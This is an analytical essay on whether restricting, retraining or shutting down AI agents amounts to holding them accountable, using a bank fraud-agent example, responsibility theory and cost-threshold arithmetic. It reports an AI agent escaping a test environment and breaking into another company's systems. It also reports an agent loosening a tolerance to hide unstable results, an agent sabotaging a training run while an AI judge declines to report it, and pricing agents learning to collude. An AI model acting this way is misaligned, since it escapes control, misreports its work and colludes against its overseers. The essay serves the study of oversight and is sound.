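# Whether restricting or shutting down an AI system counts as holding it accountable

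## The question, an example, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions as well as producing text or predictions. It may route an alert, change a configuration or block a payment, and its operators may let it do some of these things without asking anyone. When a person with that sort of authority gets something wrong, others can hold her to account by demanding an explanation, deciding whether it is good enough, and disciplining her if it is not. When an AI agent gets something wrong, its operators usually narrow what it may do, retrain it or switch it off. Some philosophers and machine ethicists regard this as holding the system to account, while others regard it as adjusting a tool.

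An invented example makes the disagreement easier to follow. A bank runs an agent that estimates the probability of fraud on each account and automatically freezes any account where the estimate exceeds 0.80. One Thursday, it estimates 0.86 for a customer who has just moved her savings to pay her rent, and freezes her account although there is no fraud. The account stays frozen over the weekend, her rent goes unpaid, and her landlord charges a late fee. The bank raises the threshold to 0.95. A month later, the agent wrongly freezes another customer's account after an estimate of 0.97, and the bank no longer lets it freeze accounts. It can only advise an employee, who decides. Eventually, the bank shuts the agent down.

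Freezing an account is an *intervention*, an action that a system takes on its own initiative to stop or change something. The agent's *action threshold*, first 0.80 and later 0.95, is the estimated probability above which it may intervene without asking a person. The bank responded by imposing *operational constraints*, or restrictions, which are changes that operators make to what a system may do. Retraining the agent would have been another such constraint.

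The bank has done something to the agent because of the errors. Whether that counts as holding the agent to account depends on what else holding someone to account involves. Philosophers developed most of their views on this with human beings in mind, so it helps to start with a human example.

### A clerk makes the same mistake

If a clerk in the agent's place thought the same transfer was probably fraud and froze the account, the same rent would go unpaid. He would have caused the harm, but it would not follow that he was morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that she is to blame. The agent caused its customer's trouble in this same sense, and both sides in the dispute can accept that.

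In his 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility", the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two meanings of moral responsibility. He called one *attributability*. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that an act is attributable to a person when it shows what sort of person she is and what she values. Suppose the clerk froze the account because he thinks customers' troubles are beneath his notice. The freeze then shows the clerk's "fundamental evaluative orientation", as Watson called it, and we may think worse of him for it. If he had instead misread one figure at the end of a double shift, he would still have frozen the account, but the act would show almost nothing about what he values.

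Watson called the other face of responsibility accountability. We demand certain conduct of one another and respond adversely when we do not get it, as when the customer complains or the branch manager reprimands the clerk. These responses are unpleasant to receive, which raises the question of whether they are fair. They may be unfair even when the conduct is attributable to the person. Suppose the clerk's indifference is real, but he learned it at a branch that praised him for every freeze and never mentioned the customers. His conduct is as attributable to him as before. However, Watson thought blame might have to soften towards someone whose circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard to acquire respect for the standard in question, though he had much grimmer upbringings in mind than a bad branch. Some philosophers, whom others label attributionists, reject this extra condition. They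 think we can blame the clerk for his conduct as long as it reflects his own judgments in the right way.

Watson described two faces of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three conceptions of it, and his later book *Responsibility From the Margins* assigned each its own set of capacities. According to Talbert's (2016) review of that book, attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. The clerk's colleagues, for example, may think he is a careless person. To be responsible in this sense, he needs cares and commitments of his own, which animals and very young children may lack, but he does not need to be any good at recognising moral reasons.

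*Answerability* in Shoemaker's scheme concerns judgment. We ask the clerk what reasons he had for freezing the account, and why he froze it instead of ringing the customer first. He can answer the second question only if he can recognise the considerations in favour of ringing her as reasons. If he can, disapproval makes sense, and so does his regret, since he might have rung her first.

Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, concerns regard for other people, and people typically respond to it with anger or gratitude. The customer is angry because the clerk gave no thought to what a frozen account would do to her. Shoemaker holds that in being angry she demands that the clerk take up her point of view and acknowledge what he did, so her anger fits only someone who can understand the demand and comply with it. Talbert doubts this last step, because people stay angry at hardened torturers and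 at the dead without much hope of a conversation.

Shoemaker built the scheme to deal with people at the edges of ordinary responsibility, and it allows someone to be responsible in one way but not in another. A psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty but be unable to answer for his judgments. It may be fair to demand that an adult with a mild intellectual disability feel what she has done, though criticizing her reasoning would be out of place. This separation is useful for a question about machines because showing that an AI system is responsible in one of these ways does not show that it is responsible in any other.

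Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, rather than three. On her view, to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. Nobody is morally responsible for his height, because he could at most be asked to explain it, and asking him to justify it would make no sense. Shoemaker had contrasted a husband who quietly disappoints his wife by giving her her least favourite flowers every anniversary with one who has several affairs and whose wife swings a golf club at him. Smith replies that both men are answerable in the same way and that the affairs are simply worse. Likewise, a clerk who freezes an account for an hour and one who freezes an account for a month would bear the same kind of responsibility but deserve responses of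 different severity.

The dispute affects the bank's case. If Smith is right, a system that cannot meet a demand for justification is not morally responsible in any sense, and no restriction will make it so. By contrast, Shoemaker wrote in his 2011 article that to hold someone to account "is precisely to sanction that person". If that were a complete account, the only question would be whether the bank's restrictions were sanctions, which is harder to answer than it sounds. From here on, a *sanction* is a burden that somebody imposes on an actor after judging it to be at fault. If the bank moves the clerk to a worse desk because the roof leaks, he bears a burden, but the bank has not sanctioned him.

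### What "accountability" means from here on

So far, "accountability" has had the meaning moral philosophers give it. People who study government and regulation use the word for a more procedural relation, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a *forum* that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This is essentially the definition given by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a manager or the injured party, and nobody has to feel resentment for the relation to exist.

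The clerk can be accountable in either sense without being accountable in the other. Suppose the bank calls him to a disciplinary hearing, where he explains what he saw on his screen, answers questions, and is cleared. He was accountable to the hearing but not blameworthy. Now suppose instead that he froze the account out of spite and nobody ever asks him about it. The customer's resentment is fitting, but the clerk is accountable to nobody.

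From here on, *accountability* has only its procedural meaning. *Blameworthiness* means being a fit target of resentment or indignation, which Shoemaker calls accountability. The two vocabularies overlap. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that an individual or group is responsible "to others for something", and a forum is one way of organising those others. The institutional usage also appears in engineering. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, says accountability makes the use of authority "attributable, reviewable, and consequential for the actor who exercises it".

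Accountability is also distinct from liability and, above all, from control. *Control* is the power to change how a thing behaves or to stop it. The bank controlled its agent throughout, as it controls the lock on its vault, and could have raised the threshold even if the agent had made no error. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or otherwise make good, and today it falls on people and organisations. The bank might have to reimburse the customer's late fee even if no employee did anything blameworthy. DeBardeleben argues that liability gives the organisation a reason to prevent and repair harm, but affects the model only indirectly, through the organisation's choices about deployment.

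*Answerability* here means being open to a justified demand for the reasons one acted on, and being able to give them. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes it from liability and sets two conditions for demanding an answer. Whoever demands it must be ready to listen, and must consider what the person is capable of now as well as what he was capable of when he acted. A clerk who has a stroke the week after the freeze may have been competent on the day and still be unable to answer for it at the hearing. Answerability is one part of accountability. A customer may be owed the clerk's reasons without having any power over him, but accountability also requires a forum that can judge those reasons and act on its judgment.

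In existing practice, the actor is a human being. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that governance frameworks make a named person, rather than the system itself, accountable for an AI system's risks. People ask whether the system can be held accountable largely because this arrangement does not always lead to the right person.

### Why anyone asked about machines

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, the worry that there is not always a person who can be held responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most theories agree on roughly three conditions for holding a person responsible: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could foresee it, and acted freely. When a system learns from data, people have less influence over the outcome and are less able to foresee it.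 Nobody at the bank wrote a rule that picked out this customer; the system learned the pattern in training, and the people who set up the training could not have predicted her case. Matthias, as quoted in Calderonio's *The Start Button Problem* (2025), says the gap opens because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". The harm is real, but it seems unjust to blame anyone for it. Calderonio's survey of the debate finds writers who accept the gap, such as Robert Sparrow, writers who think it real but solvable, such as Sven Nyholm, and writers who deny that it exists. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar John Danaher calls one version an accountability gap, where nobody is left to give a public account of the harm. If no human being fits, the remaining candidate is the system itself, and some writers have proposed holding it responsible. *Moral Responsibility of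 Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects that it is hard even to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice.

An older difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, looks similar but has a different cause. Many people could have acted differently, so responsibility exists but is spread thinly over all of them. Between 1985 and 1987, for example, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and neglected accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. The bank's case may well be another example. Some manager chose 0.80, someone else decided that a freeze needed no phone call, and nobody arranged for customers to reach a person on a Saturday.

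The word "autonomous" makes it easier to overlook such people. Engineers call a system autonomous if it performs complex tasks for long periods without a person in the loop. Philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for a rational agent that acts on principles it has reflectively endorsed. An article on AIhub calls it a category mistake to move from one meaning to the other. DeBardeleben describes a case where the two were easy to confuse. In July 2026 an agent under test at OpenAI escaped its evaluation environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, and no person had directed each step. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such requests, and had relied on containment that failed. The bank's agent acts "on its own initiative"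 only in the engineers' sense.

### Two answers, and the parts to test

Tigard (2021) answers yes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, arguing that people can hold AI systems responsible, for example through sanctions that shape a system's later conduct. Tigard grants that this differs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another.

DeBardeleben argues that restricting or shutting down an AI system does not count as holding it accountable, because an adjustment after an incident is "engineering feedback rather than institutional accountability". The system has no career or standing to lose, and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

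Accountability has several parts, and a restriction could supply some of them without the rest, so a single yes or no answer leaves out a good deal. For the bank's agent, those parts amount to six questions.

- What did each restriction do? It may have limited the harm the agent could cause (*containment*) or changed how the agent would behave (*correction*), and neither of these need be a sanction.
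- Did the prospect of a restriction affect the agent beforehand? A clerk knows about reprimands before he freezes anything, and that knowledge can influence his choice (*deterrence*).
- Can the agent give the reasons for which it froze the account?
- If its later decisions are better, is that improvement enough to count as accountability?
- Must the agent understand what the bank did to it, or suffer from it?
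- Who questioned the conduct, who judged it, and who paid the customer's late fee?

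## What tightening a threshold or shutting a system down does

The bank's agent is built around a model, a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine the score the model gives each account. Ordinary software around the model compares the score with the action threshold, holds the credentials for the payment system and logs what the agent has frozen. After an error, operators mostly change this software. Raising the threshold, for example, doesn't change the model, so it would still give the customer a score of 0.86.

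### Eight kinds of restriction

| Restriction | What changes | The model's parameters | Can operators undo it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | The agent acts alone in fewer cases | Unchanged | Yes, at once | Whoever loses money to the frauds it no longer stops |
| Human approval | A person must agree before the agent acts | Unchanged | Yes, at once | The bank, which pays the reviewer, and customers who wait |
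| Loss of tools | The agent cannot reach certain systems | Unchanged | Yes, at once | The staff who take over the work |
| Rate limit | The agent may act only so many times an hour | Unchanged | Yes, at once | People whose cases sit in the queue |
| Rollback | Operators reverse the agent's actions, or bring back an earlier version of it | Unchanged in one case, replaced in the other | Yes, if they kept both versions | Staff who make the repairs, and users who preferred the newer version |
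| Retraining | The model scores or chooses differently | Changed | Only if they kept the old parameters | The bank, and anyone harmed by new errors |
| Suspension | The agent stops running | Unchanged | Yes | Everyone who relied on it |
| Deletion | The parameters no longer exist | Destroyed | Not unless a copy survives | The bank, which loses what it spent on training |

A rate limit is the crudest of these restrictions. If the bank allows its agent ten freezes a day, the limit blocks every later freeze that day, whether correct or wrongful, whereas a stricter threshold removes the freezes most likely to be wrong. Taking away tools is also fairly blunt, but operators can justify it before the agent has made an error. DeBardeleben recommends that operators grant an agent, from the start, only the capabilities its task requires, because this limits the damage a bad action can do.

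Rollback can mean reversing an agent's action or restoring an earlier version of the agent. The bank can unfreeze the customer's account without changing the agent, or reinstate last month's version of the agent, which leaves the account frozen. Neither step recovers the landlord's late fee. DeBardeleben advises operators to prefer reversible actions and to keep the means of stopping an agent outside the agent.

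Only retraining, deletion and the return to an earlier version affect the parameters. Operators can often get much the same behaviour by changing either the parameters or the settings. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models a series of predictions to make, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind, and asked it whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. Every model had an implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which it passed half of its cases to a person. The threshold was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company.

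DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to the threshold that would be right if an error were four times as bad as a referral. At first, it made the better choice by that measure in 62 per cent of cases. Stating the ratio in its instructions hardly changed this, but also letting the model reason at length raised it to 79 per cent. Neither step changed the model's parameters. They next retrained the model on worked examples of the calculation, and it got almost every case right, including cases from a kind of task not used in training. When they withheld the accuracy figure, however, the retrained model made up figures, and its score dropped to about 84 per cent. Retraining therefore worked better than instructions here, but the procedure it taught the model still depended on outside information.

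Containment, correction and deterrence are separate effects, and a restriction may have one without the others. Any deterrence must come from the prospect of the restriction, before it takes effect. Suspending the agent contains the harm but doesn't correct the agent's behavior, which would be the same if the bank switched it back on. Retraining corrects the behavior, and it contains the harm only to the extent that the correction works.

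A stricter threshold is harder to classify. If "the agent" means the model alone, raising the threshold is containment, because the model's outputs stay the same but fewer of them lead to action. If "the agent" means the model together with its decision rule, the bank has corrected the agent, because it now behaves differently. I do not think the choice of description matters much, as long as nobody infers from "the bank corrected the agent" that the model learned something.

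### Where a threshold comes from

The 0.80 in the bank's example need not be arbitrary. Let *p* be the probability that an account is fraudulent, *H* the cost of a fraud that the bank misses, and *C* the cost of freezing an honest customer's account. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If the agent freezes the account, the chance that the customer is honest is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the agent leaves the account alone, the expected cost is *pH*. Freezing is cheaper when

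(1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a missed fraud costs $1,000 and a wrongful freeze costs $4,000, the threshold is 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. If the bank revalues a wrongful freeze at $19,000, the threshold rises to 19,000/20,000, or 0.95.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of the formula, which allows a separate cost for each of the four possible outcomes. It works only if the probabilities are accurate. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the data should also be representative and plentiful before anyone sets a threshold directly from the costs.

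Two groups of 100 accounts, one that the model scored 0.85 and one that it scored 0.97, illustrate the effect of the stricter threshold. If the scores are accurate, 85 accounts in the first group and 97 in the second are fraudulent.

| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen | 200 | 100 |
| Honest customers frozen | 18 | 3 |
| Frauds stopped automatically | 182 | 97 |
| Frauds not stopped automatically | 0 | 85 |
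| Total cost, if a wrongful freeze costs $4,000 | $72,000 | $97,000 |
| Total cost, if a wrongful freeze costs $19,000 | $342,000 | $142,000 |

The change spares 15 honest customers but lets 85 frauds through unless someone else stops them. It would leave the bank $25,000 worse off at the old valuation, but leaves it $200,000 better off at the new one. The model's scores for the 200 accounts do not change.

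The totals assume that the bank does nothing about accounts below the threshold, but an employee could review them instead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider a reviewer who costs a fixed amount and always decides correctly. Asking that reviewer is cheaper than acting unless *p* exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the review's cost to the error's cost. If a review costs $40 and a wrongful freeze costs $4,000, the agent should act alone only when *p* is above 0.99.

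Reviewers also make mistakes, so *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the probability that the reviewer is right. Leaving aside a term for the agent's remaining computing costs, the threshold becomes that probability minus the same cost ratio. If the bank's reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time and does as much damage as the agent when wrong, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.94. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, calculates the cost of reviews by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay. A bank that hires better or cheaper reviewers therefore has a reason to let its agent do less on its own, even though the agent has done nothing to prompt the change.

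### The same change with no fault judged

Suppose three banks run identical agents, and on the same morning each raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. One has held an inquiry, found its agent at fault and resolved to punish it. Another has read a court ruling that increases the compensation for wrongful freezes, and has revalued *C* at $19,000. The last has discovered that its agent's scores run 15 points too high, so that a score of 0.95 really means a probability of 0.80. (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias of this sort shifts the effective threshold by exactly the size of the bias, so adding 0.15 puts it back where the bank wanted it.)

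Anyone who inspected the three systems afterwards would find the threshold set to the same value, and could not tell from the change alone whether it was a sanction or a recalibration. A sanction requires a judgment of fault, and the bank that read the court ruling had not judged anyone to be at fault.

Changes like this are routine in cost-sensitive decision-making. Elkan advises engineers to train a classifier on the data as is, then apply the costs to the probabilities it produces. When the costs change, they can keep the classifier and recompute the decisions. Costs may also differ from one case to the next. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase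 once the probability of fraud passes about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 purchase once it passes about 4 per cent. The lower threshold gives the system far less freedom to approve the larger purchase, but it is not a punishment.

An error can be a reason for a change without being a fault, so the bank in our example was not necessarily responding to wrongdoing when it raised its threshold because of the wrongful freeze. Perhaps the bank had never thought about rent, and valued a wrongful freeze at $4,000 because it imagined a customer who could not buy groceries for an afternoon. The bank then learned from the complaint that freezes cost more than that, which it could also have learned from a survey.

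The wrongful freeze also doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong by the bank's own standards. If the scores are accurate, 14 of every 100 accounts scored 0.86 belong to honest customers, and this customer's was one of them. By choosing a threshold of 0.80, the bank accepted that it would freeze those accounts in order to stop the other 86. If anyone made a mistake, it was probably whoever set the value of *C*.

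Suspension is just as ambiguous. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. DeBardeleben explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. When it launched the models a few days earlier, Anthropic had reported low levels of misaligned behaviour and warned that their hacking abilities could do damage without safeguards. The government later lifted the restriction, and Fable 5 returned worldwide while Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. A log of which models were running that month would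 show a shutdown followed by a partial reinstatement, much like the log of a system suspended for misbehaviour and later restored.

### What the licence cases show

Human sanctions are ambiguous in the same way. A court takes away a drunk driver's licence partly to punish him and partly to keep him off the road. A driver who has had a seizure may also lose her licence, though nobody suggests that she did anything wrong. The restriction is the same for both drivers, and we still say that the court held the drunk driver to account. The example of the three banks therefore shows that we can't tell from the restriction alone whether an AI system has been sanctioned, but it doesn't show that restricting one is never a sanction.

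The drunk driver differs from the woman with the seizure only in that a court judged him to be at fault. The court also told him why he was losing his licence and set the length of the ban partly by how badly he had behaved, and he knows when he can have the licence back. A decent authority likewise gives the woman its reasons, keeps the restriction no wider than the danger requires, and tells her how to get her licence back once her doctors are satisfied. Reasons, proportion and a route to reinstatement help to make a restriction fair, whether or not it is a sanction, and some sanctions, such as lifetime bans, have no route back.

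Even so, the two cases differ in proportion and reinstatement, and we can test for those differences. The drunk driver's ban is based on what he did, so he has to serve the rest of it even if he never drinks again. The other driver's restriction is based on future danger and ends when the danger does.

Suppose the bank replaces its agent with a new one whose scores are accurate. If it raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 because freezes cost more than it had thought, the threshold should stay at 0.95. If it raised the threshold to punish the old agent, the threshold should return to 0.80, because the new agent has done nothing to be punished for. But it should also return to 0.80 if the bank was only compensating for the old agent's inflated scores, so we can't distinguish punishment from repair by replacing the agent.

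Repairing the agent shows whether a restriction was compensating for a defect or punishing the agent. Suppose the engineers fix the old agent's scores the day after the bank raises the threshold. A bank that was compensating for the defect would go back to 0.80 that afternoon, while one that was punishing the agent might keep the higher threshold for the rest of the month. It is hard to imagine any bank doing the latter, and I think this is the best evidence that ordinary restrictions on AI systems are not sanctions. But it is evidence about what operators are likely to want. They could choose to make restrictions outlast repair, and a couple of recent proposals come close to this.

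### Two proposed systems of sanctions

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, start from the ways in which governments deal with cartels. Their concern is that AI agents which set prices or bid in auctions may learn to collude, sometimes without exchanging any messages. They define sanctions as penalties that follow once someone has detected and established collusion, and that make collusion less profitable than compliance. They sort the possible sanctions on AI agents into three kinds:

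- *Reward sanctions* lower the score that an agent is trying to maximise, or its reputation on a platform.
- *Capability sanctions* take away communication channels, shared memory or tools, or shorten the period over which an agent can plan.
- *Participation sanctions* keep an agent out of the market. A platform might confine it to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it for good.

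Repeated violations, or stronger evidence of them, would bring heavier penalties. Exclusion would follow the human practice of debarment, as when the World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices.

The evidence for the reward sanctions comes from a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), in which pricing programs learned by trial and error. Without intervention, they reliably learned to keep prices high. The experimenters then added a penalty to the learning rule that applied whenever a program's price rose above the market average, and as they increased the penalty, collusion fell almost to nothing. This is good evidence that penalties can correct a program's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that sanctions work under Idowu and colleagues' own definition, because the penalty was part of how the program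 learned, and a high price triggered it without anyone having to establish that the program had colluded.

Idowu and colleagues put the same restrictions in other categories elsewhere in the paper. They treat removing an agent for a time as a sanction, but they also want people to have a "kill switch" that suspends agents before a price spiral becomes a market crash, and they class this as governance. They mention rate limits among the responses of an automated monitor. They evidently sort restrictions by purpose, which the case of the three banks suggests is necessary.

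Idowu and colleagues see several difficulties with sanctioning AI agents, two of which, attribution and identity, matter especially here. Investigators of a human cartel can trace its decisions to particular people, but it is extremely hard to say which weights or training episodes produced a collusive outcome, or whether an agent was coordinating with others or had merely found a profitable policy by chance. This is a serious problem if a restriction must rest on a judgment of fault to count as a sanction. Identity is difficult because developers can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans "Model A", its developer may deploy "Model A.1", with a 1 per cent change to the parameters and a clean record, and there is no agreed rule for when a sanctioned agent becomes a new one. Human debarment has a similar problem, since companies can re-register under new names,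 but authorities can still follow their directors. The identity problem matters less for a merely precautionary restriction, because a platform can apply it to every version that behaves dangerously, whether or not that version counts as the same agent.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a different setting, a shared knowledge base that AI agents write and edit together, somewhat like Wikipedia. An agent that breaks the rules faces escalating penalties: a warning, a rate limit, a suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. The rules treat coordinated manipulation as more serious than a bad edit. For the more severe penalties, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

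Johnson separates deterrence from containment. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know about a penalty it received an hour ago. The protocol publishes each agent's status where the agent and its operator can look it up, and Johnson hopes the prospect of losing privileges will deter agents with memories and attentive operators. The restrictions have to contain the rest by technical means. A rate limit slows an agent that could otherwise post bad edits with almost no effort, whether or not the agent knows about the limit.

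Johnson also separates punishment from *quarantine*, a protective measure for agents that malfunction. If an agent's errors look random, the protocol treats it as broken, reduces its voting weight and moves its contributions to a low-priority queue. If the errors are systematic and depend on the quality of the material, the protocol treats the agent as hostile. Quarantine does not move an agent up the ladder, and the agent returns to full participation once somebody repairs it. If nobody repairs it in time, it joins the ladder. Repair does not restore an agent at the top of the ladder. Because that restriction outlasts repair and is reserved for agents classed as persistent or serious offenders, Johnson's scheme is more plausibly a system of sanctions than anything the bank did.

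It is unknown whether the ladder achieves anything. Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two scenarios, one of which had only 25 honest agents. No agent reached even the first level, and removing the ladder changed none of the results, as Johnson acknowledges. Perhaps the protocol's reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or the ladder was too lenient. But the paper also reports that honest and broken agents wrongly received sanctions at the second level or above, at a rate of 3.3 per cent in the milder scenario, and that the rate was the same without the ladder. It is hard to see how this can be right if no agent reached the first level.

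### Restrictions that come before any error

Some restrictions apply before anything goes wrong. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) suggest that developers measure how much a system behaves as if it had intentions, and restrict it accordingly. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or morally responsible. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time) and coherence. The average score would place it at one of five levels, with boundaries at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6.

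Their example is an invented assistant that drafts commercial contracts. Its score of about 3.0 puts it at the second-highest level. They would have a lawyer approve its key clauses, limit the changes it can make alone, and stop it from carrying plans from one draft to the next. If it had scored 3 on every quality and shortening its memory lowered its temporal commitment score to 1, its average would fall to 2.6 and it would drop a level.

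A bank might impose these same restrictions after a wrongful freeze, but Chiappetta and Mahari's contract assistant is under them before it has drafted a bad clause. The closest human comparison is a learner's licence, which stops a new driver from driving alone because of what learners are like in general, regardless of what this one has done. If the assistant later inserted a ruinous clause and its operators responded by requiring approval for every change, they might only be tightening the kind of restriction they already used.

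Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but not validated it. They do not yet know whether different evaluators would give a system the same scores, and a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Counting foresight towards the total score is also awkward, because developers can lower the score by making a system plan less far ahead, as Chiappetta and Mahari suggest, and the system may then also fail to notice that a clause will ruin the client. Foresight still belongs in any test that borrows from the law of intent, since a person who foresees harm and goes ahead is usually more culpable than one who does not foresee it. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend limits on long-running tasks for systems that are persistent and act unprompted but have little foresight, although the lack of foresight would still lower such a system's total score.

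## Whether the prospect of a restriction affects what a system does

A clerk who knows that the bank disciplines people for careless freezes may ring the customer before freezing an account. If he does, the rule has changed his behaviour without being enforced. The bank's agent, by contrast, would have frozen the first customer's account whether or not the bank routinely restricted agents that make errors. For DeBardeleben, this lack of deterrence is the main reason restricting such a system does not hold it to account.

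### The accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can change the settings and resubmit the job. One setting is the convergence tolerance, the amount of error the program accepts before it treats a calculation as finished. Loosening it may let the job run to the end while hiding that the simulated physics was unstable.

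A human scientist could take the same shortcut, but she knows before she changes the tolerance that the laboratory can investigate her and restrict what she does in future. DeBardeleben says this pressure exists before any particular decision and is part of why institutions can give authority to people they don't fully trust. He also says it is often weak and sometimes unfair, and he doesn't claim that it makes people virtuous.

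The agent, by contrast, has no career that the prospect of restriction could threaten. If somebody discovers what it did, engineers may restrict it, but only after it has made the choice. The laboratory bears the consequences instead, and its staff have to change the controls. DeBardeleben calls this *accountability asymmetry*, meaning that the component that selects the action isn't the one that stands to lose by it. He therefore regards restricting the agent as engineering feedback. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems being less reliable than people, or on whether they are conscious.

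DeBardeleben accepts that an agent must predict consequences to plan well, but distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. The simulation agent may predict that a looser tolerance will conceal a modelling problem and loosen it anyway, because its operators reward finished jobs. Better prediction can also help it find shortcuts whose harms appear later. Likewise, an agent could accurately forecast its own shutdown, but the forecast would not affect its choice unless being shut down made a difference to what it was trying to achieve.

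Deterrence also fails with some people whom we plainly hold to account. Suppose the clerk freezes the account out of spite an hour before he retires, with his pension safe. The bank has little left to threaten him with, but it can still call him to a hearing and find against him. So the lack of a deterrent in one case doesn't show a lack of accountability. DeBardeleben's argument is more convincing as a claim about the whole arrangement. Banks can rely on clerks because most are not about to retire, whereas every agent of the kind he describes is always in the retiring clerk's position. Deterrence isn't enough for accountability either, since a mugger deters his victim from shouting without holding him to account for anything.

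DeBardeleben would replace the missing pressure with checks that operate before the system acts. He calls this *engineered heterogeneity*, meaning that the process proposing an action must not be the only one that approves it. A second AI model is not automatically a separate check. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

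### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the classic account of deterrence in 1968. As Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) summarise it in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, a rational actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *q* the chance that somebody detects it, and *L* the loss that follows detection. The loss comes later than the gain, so let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the actor gives to the future. The penalty deters when

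δ*qL* > *g*.

Both *g* and *L* include only what matters to the actor's own objective. With a gain of 10, a detection chance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9, a loss of 100 makes the left side 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. That is more than 10, so the actor complies. If the loss is 0, the left side is 0 however much monitoring there is. The smallest loss that would deter this actor is a little over 22.

Now suppose that the actor can drop its name and return under a new one, and that doing so means a loss of 5. It will never lose more than 5, because it would change its name rather than accept the loss of 100. The left side falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25. Even certain and immediate detection would raise it only to 5, half of what the actor gains. This is a problem for sanction schemes, because the developer of a banned "Model A" can bring it back as "Model A.1".

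In these terms, DeBardeleben claims that *L* is zero for most AI systems now in use. Shutting down the fraud agent may cost the bank a great deal, but that loss belongs in the bank's calculation, where it can deter the manager who chooses the threshold.

### A fixed policy, a learner and a planner

The bank's agent follows a fixed policy, with a threshold set outside it. The prospect of a stricter threshold cannot affect any step between the score and the freeze. The bank could add the number of recent complaints to the model's inputs, but because the bank trained the model to estimate fraud, the number would affect the score only as evidence of fraud. Because the agent also has nothing to gain from a wrongful freeze, the concept of deterrence does not apply to it.

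If the bank subtracts points from a learning system for every account it wrongly freezes and then updates the system's parameters, the next version will freeze fewer honest customers' accounts. This is correction, because the bank has changed the next version, and the version that made the error chose without regard to the penalty.

However, some learning systems estimate how much reward will follow each action, including reward that comes much later. Suppose wrongful freezes in training regularly led to a day's suspension, during which the system received no reward. Its estimate for a doubtful freeze would fall, and it would then avoid such freezes because of a loss that had not happened yet. This is quite close to deterrence, except that the system must first go through the suspensions in training, whereas the clerk can respond to a rule he reads on the noticeboard that morning.

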